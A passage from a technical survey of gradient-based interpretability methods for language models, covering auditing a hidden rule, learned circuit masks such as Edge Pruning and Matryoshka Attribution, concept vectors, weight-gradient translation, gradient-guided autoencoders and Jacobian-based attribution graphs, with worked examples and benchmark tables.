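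The difference is larger when we measure only whether the auditor named the right fields. Zhong and colleagues used the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly included fields. In the group without explanations, the score was 61.6% with no tool, 73.6% with the gradient and 78.4% with RelP. The gradient shows which fields matter but not the thresholds in the rule, such as "year after 2015", and the auditor needs both to make correct predictions. For rules with four fields, the auditor predicted only 57% to 61% of the answers with every method, even though RelP raised the F1 score by 22.7 points. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead in accuracy grew to about 10 points.

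To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that each tool gave to five fields with two possible values each. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores for RelP, 19% for the plain gradient, and 2% for the logit lens. Another 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores came from which field was being scored. Those scores mostly reflected what was in the prompt, which the auditor could already read. The autoencoder tool selected features by their gradients, yet the features' scores contained almost no information about the rule. The useful signal was lost somewhere between the gradient and the descriptions of the features.

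A simple program that used no information from inside the model predicted the answers nearly as well as RelP. It searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and took a vote among them. It predicted 77.1% of the answers in the group without explanations, 76.3% in the truthful group and 78.5% in the misleading group. RelP's lead ranges from 0.2 to 3.1 points. The comparison is a little unfair, because the program searches only decision trees and the rule is a decision tree. Still, it suggests that gradients partly helped the auditor work out things that a better reasoner could have worked out from the examples. The program was much worse than RelP at naming the right fields, with an F1 score of 68.0%, so the gradients did provide some information that the examples alone did not.

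Zhong and colleagues also gave an AI coding agent about 25 hours to build a better auditing tool. The agent tried 78 variants and improved on RelP by 1 to 2 points, mostly by presenting the same information better, but it found no new source of information about the rule.

The task suits gradients unusually well because the secret rule depends on labelled parts of the prompt, and an input gradient gives a score for each part. Finding a hidden goal that no single field expresses would be a different problem. The auditor also could not choose its inputs. If it could, it could change each of the ten fields in turn and see whether the answer changes. That would take only about ten more runs and might make the gradients unnecessary.

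### Longer answers and larger models

In all these tests, the methods explain a choice between two next tokens, such as two names, two verb forms, or yes and no. None of the tests covers an answer of several sentences. The benchmark also ranks components for a task as a whole, so it gives little guidance on which method to trust for a single prompt.

The largest model in the benchmark has 8 billion weights, and the models in *Pando* have 2 billion. There are reasons to expect the ranking to change with size. Attribution patching was much worse at predicting the effects of patching attention outputs in GPT-2 Large than in GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues had to leave exact edge patching out of most comparisons on the larger models because it took too long. On a much larger model, researchers would therefore rely more on gradient estimates and be less able to check them all.

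## Learning which components matter by repeated gradient steps

The methods so far compute scores directly from a model's gradients. Integrated gradients uses many gradients, but takes them at points chosen in advance. A learned mask gives each component a weight that controls how much of its activation is kept. Gradient descent adjusts these weights while the model's own weights stay fixed, so each gradient determines where the next one is taken.

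### A mask between two activations

Give a component a mask weight α between 0 and 1, and replace its activation with

α · (its own activation) + (1 − α) · (its counterfactual activation)

A component works normally when its mask weight α is 1 and is fully patched when α is 0. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to α is the difference between the normal and patched activations multiplied by the intermediate gradient, which is the attribution patching score. Attribution patching computes this score once, with every mask weight at 1, while mask learning recomputes it after each small change to the weights.

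The three heads from the previous section show why this helps. With mask weights a, b and c, the output is

y = 3·(1 − relu(1 − a − b)) + 0.5·c

As before, the slopes for a and b are zero when all three weights are 1. Gradient descent now minimises −y + λ·(a + b + c), where λ = 1 sets the penalty for keeping components. At first, only the penalty acts on a and b, so both fall. Once a + b drops below 1, lowering either weight reduces y by 3 per unit but the penalty by only 1, so gradient descent pushes them back up. Their sum settles around 1. Head C adds only 0.5 per unit of c to y but 1 to the penalty, so c falls to 0.

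The example also shows two difficulties. First, the result depends on λ. If λ is below 0.5, the mask keeps C as well, and if λ is above 3, it removes everything. Second, a = b = 0.5 is as good a solution as a = 1 and b = 0, but a circuit has to either include a head or leave it out.

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) introduced DiffMask, an early method of this kind for input tokens. A simple second model takes the hidden layers as input and predicts which tokens to keep, so DiffMask doesn't need a separate search for each new text. In one example, a 24-layer question-answering model needed 13 to 16 layers before it could discard the phrase "Santa Clara Marriott" as irrelevant.

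DiffMask addresses a problem with searching for the smallest input that preserves a prediction. If a model has to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s, a single 8 is enough to preserve the answer "yes", but it is a poor explanation of a decision that depended on counting. Similarly, a small circuit can preserve a model's output while leaving out components the model used to produce it.

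### Edge Pruning

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts a mask weight on every edge, so each component reads its own mixture of clean and counterfactual outputs from earlier components. A single running total therefore no longer works, and the program needs more memory to store all those outputs separately.

To push the weights towards 0 or 1, Edge Pruning adds random noise to each one during training, stretches the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, and cuts off whatever lies outside 0 to 1. Many weights therefore land exactly on 0 or 1. The number of edges kept has no useful gradient, but its expected value under this noise does. The training loss is the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, plus a penalty

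λ1·(t − s) + λ2·(t − s)²

where s is the current share of edges removed and t is the target. The training procedure raises t gradually, and it increases λ1 and λ2 for as long as s lags behind. At the end, it rounds every weight to 0 or 1.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared this with ACDC, which patches edges one at a time, and with edge attribution patching. The task was to complete sentences of the John and Mary type in GPT-2 Small, and each circuit kept about 3.4% of the edges:

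| Method | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 0.92 | too slow to run | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 s | 3.47 | 12,260 s | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 0.25 | 3,042 s | 0.20 |

A lower divergence is better, and choosing between the two names at random would give 0.69. Only the Edge Pruning circuit does better than that. Bhaskar and colleagues note that Edge Pruning is also the fastest method with 100,000 examples, but this is little advantage over attribution patching, which gained nothing from the extra examples. In practice, the choice is between attribution patching, which finds a poor circuit in 21 seconds, and Edge Pruning, which finds a good one in 46 minutes. The comparison leaves out EAP-IG, the version of attribution patching that averages gradients.

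Edge Pruning exactly recovered the correct circuits in two small transformers built from known programs. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". The circuit answered 79% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. Finding it took about 35 hours on 32 high-end GPUs.

The method needs a lot of adjustment. With masks on edges alone, training tended to stall before it had removed enough of them, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a second set of masks that can switch off whole components. To push the model towards the sparsity they wanted, they often had to set the target sparsity above 1, which would mean removing more than all the edges. For one of the two known programs, the strength of the penalty was hard to set until they trained for much longer. Each run produces a circuit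 of only one size, so comparing sizes takes a separate run for each.

They also repeated the search from 12 random starting points. The resulting circuits were similar in size and faithfulness, but any two of them typically shared only 50% to 70% of the edges found in either. We would expect this if the model contains interchangeable parts like heads A and B. The model therefore may not need every edge that appears in a learned circuit.

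### Matryoshka Attribution, step by step

Matryoshka Attribution, the method that Arora and colleagues developed, removes the sparsity penalty. It gives each component a score s, starting at 0, and learns one ranking for circuits of every size. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random budget k between 1 and N − 1, where N is the number of components.
2. Draw a prompt pair and store the activations from the counterfactual prompt.
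3. Turn the scores into mask weights α = σ(s + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Choose the constant c so that the weights add up to k.
4. Run the model on the clean prompt, mixing each component's activation with its counterfactual one according to its weight.
5. Compute the loss, which in the main experiments is the logit difference with its sign reversed.
6. Run a backward pass to the scores and update them.

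Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, c is about −1.11 and the mask weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, c is about 1.11 and the weights are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so a larger circuit always contains the smaller ones.

The budget serves the same purpose as the penalty, because a component can gain weight only if others lose it. Randomizing the budget makes the ranking useful at all circuit sizes, so after training, the highest-scoring components form a circuit of whatever size is needed.

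### Why the first step is integrated gradients

Let G_H be the gradient times input score of component H in the partly masked run, with the logit difference y as the output. Raising the score of H raises its own mask weight and lowers all the others slightly, because the total must stay at k. Working through the chain rule gives

∂y/∂s_H = α_H·(1 − α_H) · (G_H − Ḡ)

where Ḡ is an average of G over all components, weighted by α·(1 − α). A component therefore gains score only if restoring it helps more than restoring its competitors would.

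Before the first update, all scores are 0, so every mask weight equals k/N. Call this fraction t. Setting every weight to t puts the model a fraction t of the way from the counterfactual run to the clean one. Because k is random, t is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the first update is on average proportional to

∫₀¹ t(1 − t) · (G_H(t) − Ḡ(t)) dt

Without the factor t(1 − t) and the subtraction of Ḡ, this would be integrated gradients. The factor gives more weight to the middle of the path than to its ends. The subtraction centres the scores around zero and doesn't change their order. (The formula treats k as continuous, which is accurate when there are many components.)

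Integrated gradients gives 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 for heads A, B and C. The extra weight on the middle of the path doesn't change these values in this example, and subtracting their average gives 0.33, 0.33 and −0.67.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but Arora and colleagues mostly used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update for each score. If Adam's smoothing constant is very small, the first update depends only on the signs of the gradients, not their sizes. This did no harm for whole heads and blocks, but it made the rankings of single neurons much worse until the researchers raised the constant from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻².

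### What the later steps add

After the first update, the components no longer have equal mask weights, so each gradient depends on which other components already have high weights. In the example, if A is slightly ahead of B, its lead grows. With a budget of 2, A soon has a weight near 1 and supplies the main effect alone. The slope for B is then 0, while the slope for C is still 0.5, so C overtakes B. With a budget of 1, B and C both have weights near 0, where the mask function is almost flat, so further steps hardly change their scores.

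The final order is A, C, B. The circuit with only A and C outputs 3.5, the same as the full model, compared with 3 for A and B, the top two heads by integrated gradients. No score computed from the first step alone could produce this order, because A and B look equally useful until one of them is in place.

Competition for the budget seems to matter a good deal. When Arora and colleagues blocked the gradient through the constant c, which removes the subtraction of Ḡ, the average score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark fell from 2.06 to 1.39.

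### Scores on the benchmark

The table shows validation-set averages over the benchmark's twelve task-model pairs. CPR rewards a high logit difference at every circuit size, while compactness rewards small circuits that still score the right answer above the wrong one. Node Pruning is Edge Pruning applied to whole components, and DBM is a simpler mask with a penalty on the size of its weights.

| Components | Method | Backward passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
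|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Heads and blocks | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Heads and blocks | Node Pruning | 3,000 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Heads and blocks | DBM | 3,000 | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Heads and blocks | Matryoshka, no learning | 500 | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Heads and blocks | Matryoshka | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| Edges | EAP-IG, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.61 | 0.94 |
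| Edges | Edge Pruning | 5,000 | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Edges | Matryoshka | 5,000 | 6.59 | 0.83 |

On CPR, Matryoshka Attribution scores much higher than both the gradient methods and the other masks, and it needs no more computation than a careful use of integrated gradients. Training for ten times as long raises its score for heads and blocks to 2.30.

Integrated gradients scores about the same as the learned method on compactness for heads and blocks, and better for edges. Adding learning raises CPR from 1.33 to 2.06 but compactness only from 0.47 to 0.48, so it barely improves the smallest circuits that still get the answer right.

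This depends partly on which budgets the training uses. Budgets drawn uniformly are rarely small. With a million edges, only one step in a hundred has a budget below 10,000. Arora and colleagues also tried drawing the budget uniformly on a logarithmic scale. With plain gradient descent on edges, this version reaches a compactness of about 0.94, matching EAP-IG, and still has a CPR of 5.89.

The other masks are at a disadvantage because they are trained for one circuit size and tested at ten, so Arora and colleagues also trained them at several sparsities and used the appropriate run for each size. On the test set, Matryoshka's lead on heads and blocks then fell from 0.44 over Node Pruning and 0.59 over DBM to 0.21 over both, but training the separate runs took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka. The separate runs also produced nearly nested circuits. On average, a larger circuit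 contained 97% of the components in a smaller one for DBM, and 90% for Node Pruning. Forcing the circuits to be nested therefore probably loses little on these tasks.

### A higher score is not always a truer explanation

Circuits that matched the model would have a CPR of 1, so 6.59 is a strange result for circuits meant to describe it. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, the score is 10.59. Training on the logit difference rewards removing edges that work against the right answer, even if the model normally uses them.

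CPR depends heavily on the training loss. On ten tasks with whole heads and blocks, the average CPR was 1.67 when Arora and colleagues trained on the logit difference, 1.26 with the standard loss for predicting the right token, and 0.98 with the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. Integrated gradients averages 1.17 on the same tasks, so the KL ranking scores below it. Compactness was 0.52 with all three losses, so the KL ranking's small circuits are just as good at getting the answer right as those from the other two. The KL version seems the better choice for explaining what the model normally does, despite its lower CPR.

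There is more direct evidence that a mask can score well on CPR, by producing a very high logit difference, without finding the neurons that do the calculation. For four arithmetic tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues had used interventions to identify important neurons in layer 18. Arora and colleagues checked whether each method ranked these neurons highly. Node Pruning and DBM did no better than chance, although their average CPR on these tasks was 2.8 and 3.5, against 1.1 for integrated gradients. Matryoshka Attribution did no better than chance with Adam's usual smoothing constant, but matched or beat integrated gradients with the larger constant or with plain gradient descent.

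Learned masks sometimes find components that single patches miss. In GPT-2 Small, head 6 of layer 9 belongs to the published circuit for the names task. Integrated gradients and activation patching rank it near the bottom, while all the learned masks give it a high score. But AttnLRP also scores it highly without learning a mask, so this head isn't evidence of an advantage specific to learning.

The strongest argument for learned masks is that we can train them for the question we want to answer. When Arora and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of counterfactual values, the best gradient methods lost much of their advantage, but Matryoshka Attribution still did well after training with zeros. They also trained it to find components whose replacement changes the answer, rather than components that preserve the answer when everything else is replaced. Each version did better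 on the test it was trained for than on the other test. A learned ranking is therefore specific to the question it was trained for, and optimising the benchmark's measure improves the explanation only if that measure captures what we want to know.

The method's developers made these comparisons and also tuned the competing methods. They report that their edge rankings lead the benchmark's official leaderboard with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The leaderboard uses secret test examples, so the method is unlikely to have merely memorised its training prompts. But it scores entries by the same logit difference that the method maximises, so a replication would be most useful if it measured something else, such as how well the rankings recover known circuits.

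## Reading a gradient as a direction

Almost every method so far reduces a component's gradient to one number. The gradient at one position of GPT-2 XL's residual stream has 1,600 entries, and gradient times input combines them into a single score. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the gradient is (2, 1), one head adds (1, 0) to the residual stream, and another adds (0, 2). If the first axis encodes whether the subject is plural and the second encodes tense, the heads add different information, but both score 2.

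The full gradient keeps this information. It points in the direction where a small step raises the output fastest, so it describes what the later layers respond to, which can differ from what the activation contains. For example, if the output is the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is", the gradient may point towards "plural" even when the subject is singular, because making the subject plural would raise the output.

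One way to keep more of the gradient is to compare its pattern across inputs. Lo, Cohen and Ding, in *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognise 15 people and computed the size of the gradient for each of its 23 feature maps. The pattern looked similar across photos of the same person and different between people, but they judged this by eye, from three photos each of three people. When they set the ten maps with the largest gradients for a person to zero, the network failed on nearly all faces. Setting the ten with the smallest gradients to zero left the error below 25%. This supports using the gradient to rank feature maps, but it doesn't show what the patterns mean.

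### The derivative along a concept

To give a direction a meaning, we can define it with examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, do this with a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, the steps are:

1. Collect photos of striped things and a set of random photos.
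2. Run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at one layer.
3. Take the vector v of length 1 at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photo, compute S = g · v, where g is the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to that layer's activations.
5. Report the share of zebra photos for which S is positive.

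If g is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit by about 0.4 times the length of the step.

Even a meaningless set of photos produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically train the linear classifier 500 times with different random photos. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

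The TCAV paper also reports an experiment in which the scores could be checked. The researchers printed captions on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. They measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing its accuracy on photos without captions. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed this accuracy. When 50 people looked at saliency maps for two of the networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

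The score counts only signs, so a concept that raises the logit by a negligible amount on every photo scores a perfect 1. The significance test doesn't help much, because with 500 runs even a small departure from 0.5 can be significant. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper about attacks on concept-based explanations, describes a version that averages S instead of counting signs.

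A more basic problem is that the best direction for recognising a concept may be the wrong direction for predicting its effect. Suppose that a layer has two activations,

a1 = c + n

a2 = n

where c is 1 for striped photos and 0 for others, and n is the brightness. A linear classifier can recover c perfectly by computing a1 − a2, so v points along (1, −1). But adding stripes without changing the brightness moves the activations by (1, 0). If the zebra logit is a1 + 2·a2, stripes raise it by 1, while the slope along v is (1 − 2)/√2 = −0.71. TCAV would conclude that stripes count against "zebra" in every photo. Training the classifier 500 times would give about the same v each time, so the result would pass the significance test. Subtracting the average activations of the random photos from those of the striped ones would give the correct direction, (1, 0), as long as both sets are equally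 bright on average.

### A weight gradient is a sum of outer products

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the weight gradients that training uses to update a model and translates them directly into words.

Suppose that a layer computes z = xW from an input vector x and a weight matrix W, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The weight in row i and column j multiplies xᵢ and contributes to zⱼ, so its gradient is xᵢ·δⱼ. The whole matrix of gradients is the outer product of x and δ:

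∂L/∂W = xᵀδ

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of δ, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most 1. A language model uses the same W at every token position, and the gradients from the n positions add up:

∂L/∂W = Σᵢ₌₁..ₙ xᵢᵀδᵢ

A sum of n rank-1 matrices has rank at most n, so the gradient's rank can't exceed the number of tokens.

For example, take two tokens with inputs x1 = (1, 2) and x2 = (0, 1) and error vectors δ1 = (3, −1) and δ2 = (1, 1). Their outer products and the total gradient are

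| | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (3, −1) | (0, 0) | (3, −1) |
| Row 2 | (6, −2) | (1, 1) | (7, −1) |

In the first token's matrix, the second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1. In the total, neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2.

The result is more useful for large matrices. An MLP matrix in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, or about 10 million. Its gradient for a ten-token prompt consists of ten pairs of vectors (80,000 numbers in total), few enough for a researcher to examine.

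Katz and colleagues measured the rank for 100 prompts in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. It equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time in every layer except the last. In the last layer it was 1, because only the MLP output at the final token affects the prediction. The formula is exact for one prompt, but the weight changes in ordinary training are harder to decompose, because a batch contains many prompts and the rescaling done by optimisers such as Adam can also raise the rank.

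### Translating the vectors into tokens

Katz and colleagues translate the vectors with the logit lens, which works only on vectors of the residual stream's width. In an MLP block, the input x to the first weight matrix has this width, and so does the error vector δ of the second. They therefore use x to read the first matrix's gradient and δ to read the second's.

The formula for δ at the top of the network shows what to expect. Let eₖ be the vector whose dot product with the final residual stream gives the logit of token k, and let pₖ be that token's probability. The loss is −log pₜ, where t is the token that the model should learn to predict. Ignoring layer normalisation, the error vector that enters the last MLP block from above is

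δ = (pₜ − 1)·eₜ + Σₖ≠ₜ pₖ·eₖ

Suppose the prompt is "Lionel Messi plays for" and the target is "Paris", but the model gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.7, "Madrid" 0.2 and "Paris" 0.1. Then δ is 0.7 times the vector for "Barcelona", plus 0.2 times the vector for "Madrid", minus 0.9 times the vector for "Paris". Training subtracts the gradient, so it adds the "Paris" vector and subtracts the other two. Because the target has a negative coefficient in δ, Katz and colleagues look for it among the tokens that the logit lens ranks lowest.

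In the edit of this prompt, "Paris" did appear near the bottom of the ranking in most layers. In Llama 2, the top of the ranking included "Barcelona" and sometimes "Argentina", which the update would make less likely. When "Obama grew up in" was edited to give the answer "Paris", the lowest-ranked tokens also included "Macron". Over 100 edits, the error vector at the final token ranked the target among the least likely tokens in nearly all layers. The translations were less readable in the early layers, and vectors close to zero gave arbitrary tokens.

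This evidence comes from inspection. "Paris" remains readable many layers below the top of the network. This is more informative than finding it at the top, where the formula guarantees that its vector is present. Residual connections carry the original error vector backward unchanged, but each block adds its own contribution, which could have obscured it.

### How an edit stores new information

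Katz and colleagues call the effect of one training step on an MLP block "imprint and shift". The imprint happens in the first matrix, where the step changes each neuron's input weights by a positive or negative multiple of the input x. The neuron then responds more or less strongly when it receives the same input again.

In the second matrix, the step changes each neuron's output weights by a multiple of δ. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and a neuron's activation is 2. Its output weights change by −0.1·2·δ = −0.2·δ, so when the same input is run again, the neuron adds 2·(−0.2·δ) = −0.4·δ to the block's output. If the activation is −0.1, the weights change by +0.01·δ, and the neuron adds −0.1·0.01·δ = −0.001·δ. The sign of the activation cancels, so every active neuron shifts the output towards the target.

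To test this account, they tried to edit facts without a backward pass. They ran the model once, took the final token's input x to the second matrix of one MLP block, and added a multiple of xᵀeₜ to that matrix. If the account is right, this should work roughly as well as training. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of one block and with three specialised editing methods, on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The table shows accuracy in percent:

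| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar prompts that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuning MLP block 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 |
| Adding xᵀeₜ to block 35 | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 11.0 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.7 |

The shortcut behaves much like fine-tuning the same block, including the damage to similar prompts. This is good evidence that the shift describes what a training step does in this block, but weaker evidence about how models store knowledge. Block 35 is late in a 48-layer model, so the edit may just push "Paris" into the output whenever the input resembles the edited prompt. Katz and colleagues warn that such tests can fail to distinguish editing from shifting the output. They also chose the block and step size that worked best on this benchmark. The account covers only one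 update on one prompt, whereas a model learns from many updates on many texts.

### Choosing autoencoder features by their effect

Sparse feature circuits use gradients to score the features of a trained autoencoder. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) uses them during training to influence which features the autoencoder learns. Standard training penalizes reconstruction errors of the same length equally, but Olmo and colleagues found that a change's effect on the model's loss could vary by a factor of up to 1,000 depending on the direction of the change. A standard autoencoder can therefore neglect a feature that is small but matters a lot to the output.

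They start from a type of autoencoder that keeps only the k largest coefficients at each token and sets the rest to zero. Their version, the g-SAE, keeps the k features with the largest values of

zᵢ · (1 + β·|dᵢ · g|)

where zᵢ is the feature's coefficient, dᵢ its direction, g the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation, and β a constant, set to 100,000. Suppose that one feature has a coefficient of 3 and |d · g| = 0.00001, and another has a coefficient of 1 and |d · g| = 0.0001. Their values are 3·(1 + 1) = 6 and 1·(1 + 10) = 11, so the second feature takes priority although its coefficient is smaller. The gradient affects only this choice. The autoencoder still uses the original coefficients and trains on the reconstruction error.

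In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, with 32 features active at a time, 34% of the g-SAE's features were permanently inactive, compared with 43% for the standard version. Replacing the model's activations with the g-SAE's reconstructions also raised the loss slightly less than using the standard version's. Three people who rated features without knowing which autoencoder they came from found the two types about equally interpretable.

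The largest gain was in steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Olmo and colleagues multiplied each direction by the model's output matrix to find the tokens it favours, then measured how much steering raised the probability of those tokens. The average increase was over five times as large with g-SAE features as with standard ones, and unrelated tokens gained less. The most effective features of the two autoencoders were about equally strong, and the average rose mainly because fewer g-SAE features had no effect.

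This result is based on interventions, but it covers only single tokens in GPT-2. Olmo and colleagues leave open whether the features are also better for steering broader behaviour. Whether a feature counts as active also depends on a token the model hasn't received yet, because the loss is calculated from the actual next token. This makes the features harder to interpret as a description of what the model represents at that point.

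### Detecting a concept and changing it

The zebra example suggests that recognising a concept and changing it may call for different directions. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, tested this on 15 tasks and ten language models. They built directions from pairs of words that fit the same context but differ in one concept, such as "she" and "he" for gender. For each pair, they took the difference between one of three quantities:

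- the activations after the model reads each word,
- the gradient of the loss for each word with respect to the activations,
- the gradient of the loss for each word with respect to the weights.

Averaging the differences over many contexts gives a direction for the concept. To detect the concept in a new example, they measured how closely the example's activations or gradients aligned with this direction. To intervene, they added the direction to the model's activations or weights and measured the change in its behaviour.

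Activation directions worked best for detection and gradient directions for intervention. Weight gradients had the strongest effect, but activation gradients achieved most of that gain, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on editing weights. Drechsel and Herbold also trained a small single-feature encoder and decoder as an alternative to averaging, which made detection worse and didn't consistently improve intervention.

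The formula for δ at the top of the network helps explain the result. The gradients for "she" and "he" in the same context contain the same probabilities pₖ, so subtracting the "he" gradient from the "she" gradient cancels them. This leaves the output vector for "he" minus the output vector for "she", and moving against that difference raises the logit for "she" relative to "he". A direction built from gradients is therefore good at changing the answer, at least near the output. With a single text there is nothing to subtract, so the gradient also includes the output vectors of every other word the model considered likely, which may be why gradients are worse at detection.

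Timing could be another reason. Before the model reads "she" or "he", its activations are the same whichever word follows, so activation methods have to use activations from after it reads the word. But an intervention has to act earlier, when the model is predicting the word. Drechsel and Herbold tested this explanation with pretrained sparse autoencoders. Choosing features from the activations before the word improved intervention on most models, but it still worked far less well than the gradient methods, so timing is at most part of the explanation.

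### Gradients recorded during training

The gradients in the previous experiments come from finished models. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* describes an early attempt to read weight gradients while a model learns. The researchers trained language models with three layers and 12 million weights on Wikipedia text, and recorded how each training example changed each weight. For weights with unusually large changes, they looked for words that were more common in the examples that caused those changes than in all the training data.

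This linked one neuron in the last layer to "war", among other words. When the researchers set the neuron to zero, the prediction changed in 56% of the 232 cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after the change. In the examples they show, the prediction changed to "war", so the neuron seems to have been suppressing the word. They could not have found the neuron from activations alone, because it was not among the most or least active neurons on "war".

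The test confirms that the neuron affects predictions of "war", but not that this is its main role. Removing it changed 57% of predictions involving "film", a word the method had not linked to the neuron. Of the 46 neurons the method flagged, 23 had a recognisable connection to particular words, and none of these were in the first two layers. The researchers could not interpret the changes in attention heads. They tried several statistics for choosing the words before one gave sensible results, so the method might need similar adjustment on another model.

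The recordings took up 882 gigabytes. The researchers estimate that the same recordings for a model the size of GPT-3 would take up 490 exabytes, over 500 million times as much, though they consider this feasible. The outer-product formula would save some space, because the vectors x and δ can be stored instead of the full gradient. For a 200 × 200 matrix and a 35-token example, these vectors contain 14,000 numbers, compared with 40,000 for the full gradient.

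Later work looks for patterns shared by many training examples. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 5,000 instructions with answers and computed each example's gradient with respect to the 2.2 million weights being trained. Rosser then compressed the gradients, rescaled them so that the most sensitive directions would not dominate, and trained a sparse dictionary on them. The dictionary represents each gradient as a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a set of 500, much as a sparse autoencoder represents activations.

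To check whether each atom captured something consistent, Rosser computed the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 examples that used it most. Only 43 atoms scored above 0.1, and only 5 above 0.5. The highest-scoring atoms corresponded to kinds of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and simple arithmetic, rather than subjects such as history or science. These labels come from reading the examples. Rosser cites two related projects. One grouped training examples by their gradients and recovered their types almost perfectly, and the other found steerable directions in the gradients of an image generator.

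Rosser tested five atoms by adding them to the model's weights or subtracting them, at five strengths. The table shows how often the behaviour occurred in 100 test answers, in percent, with the highest and lowest rates over all ten settings:

| Behaviour | Consistency of the atom | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 0.10 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Code blocks | 0.20 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
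| Yes/no answers | 0.65 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Asking for missing input | 0.11 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.10 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

The consistency score did not predict how well an atom worked, since the atom for bulleted lists had one of the lowest scores and the largest effect. The increases are better evidence than the decreases. At high strengths, the yes/no atom made the model incoherent, and a damaged model also stops giving yes/no answers. Damage alone is much less likely to make a model write bulleted lists in 94% of its answers. Random changes to the weights might also suppress some of these behaviours, so a comparison with random directions of the same size would be useful.

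## Jacobians and second derivatives: how internal parts act on each other

Nearly all the gradients so far have been gradients of the model's output. They can show that two components both affect an answer, but not whether one works through the other. Suppose a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and two of its features, "Texas" and "say Austin", both have high scores. The first may activate the second, or they may act separately. To find out, we need the derivative of "say Austin" with respect to "Texas".

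### Computing with a Jacobian without building it

The Jacobian of one layer with respect to an earlier one is the matrix of all such derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is ∂bᵢ/∂aⱼ, the rate at which activation i of the later layer changes with activation j of the earlier one. In the small network from the first section, h1 = relu(x1 + x2) and h2 = relu(x1 − x2). At the input (2, 1), the Jacobian of the hidden layer with respect to the input is

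[1  1]
[1 −1]

In GPT-2 XL, the Jacobian between the residual streams of two layers at a single token position has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or 2.56 million. But we rarely need the whole matrix, because we can multiply it by a vector without computing the matrix itself.

Multiplying the Jacobian J on the left by a row vector u gives uJ, the gradient of the weighted sum u·b. This sum is a single number, so one backward pass that starts from u instead of 1 computes its gradient. With u = (2, −1), the small network's output weights, the result is (1, 3), the gradient from the first section. Multiplying J on the right by a column vector v gives Jv, the rate at which the later layer changes as the earlier one moves along v. One forward pass can compute this if the software carries a derivative along with each value. With v = (1, 0), the result is (1, 1), so raising x1 slightly raises h1 and h2 by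 equal amounts.

If one feature writes to the residual stream along a vector d, and a later feature reads from it with a vector e, the effect of the first on the second is e·J·d. One backward pass starting from e gives eJ, and the dot product of eJ with each earlier feature's d gives that feature's effect on the later one.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph does this for every active feature on a prompt. Its nodes include the input tokens, the active features and the likely output tokens, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built such graphs for a small 18-layer language model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

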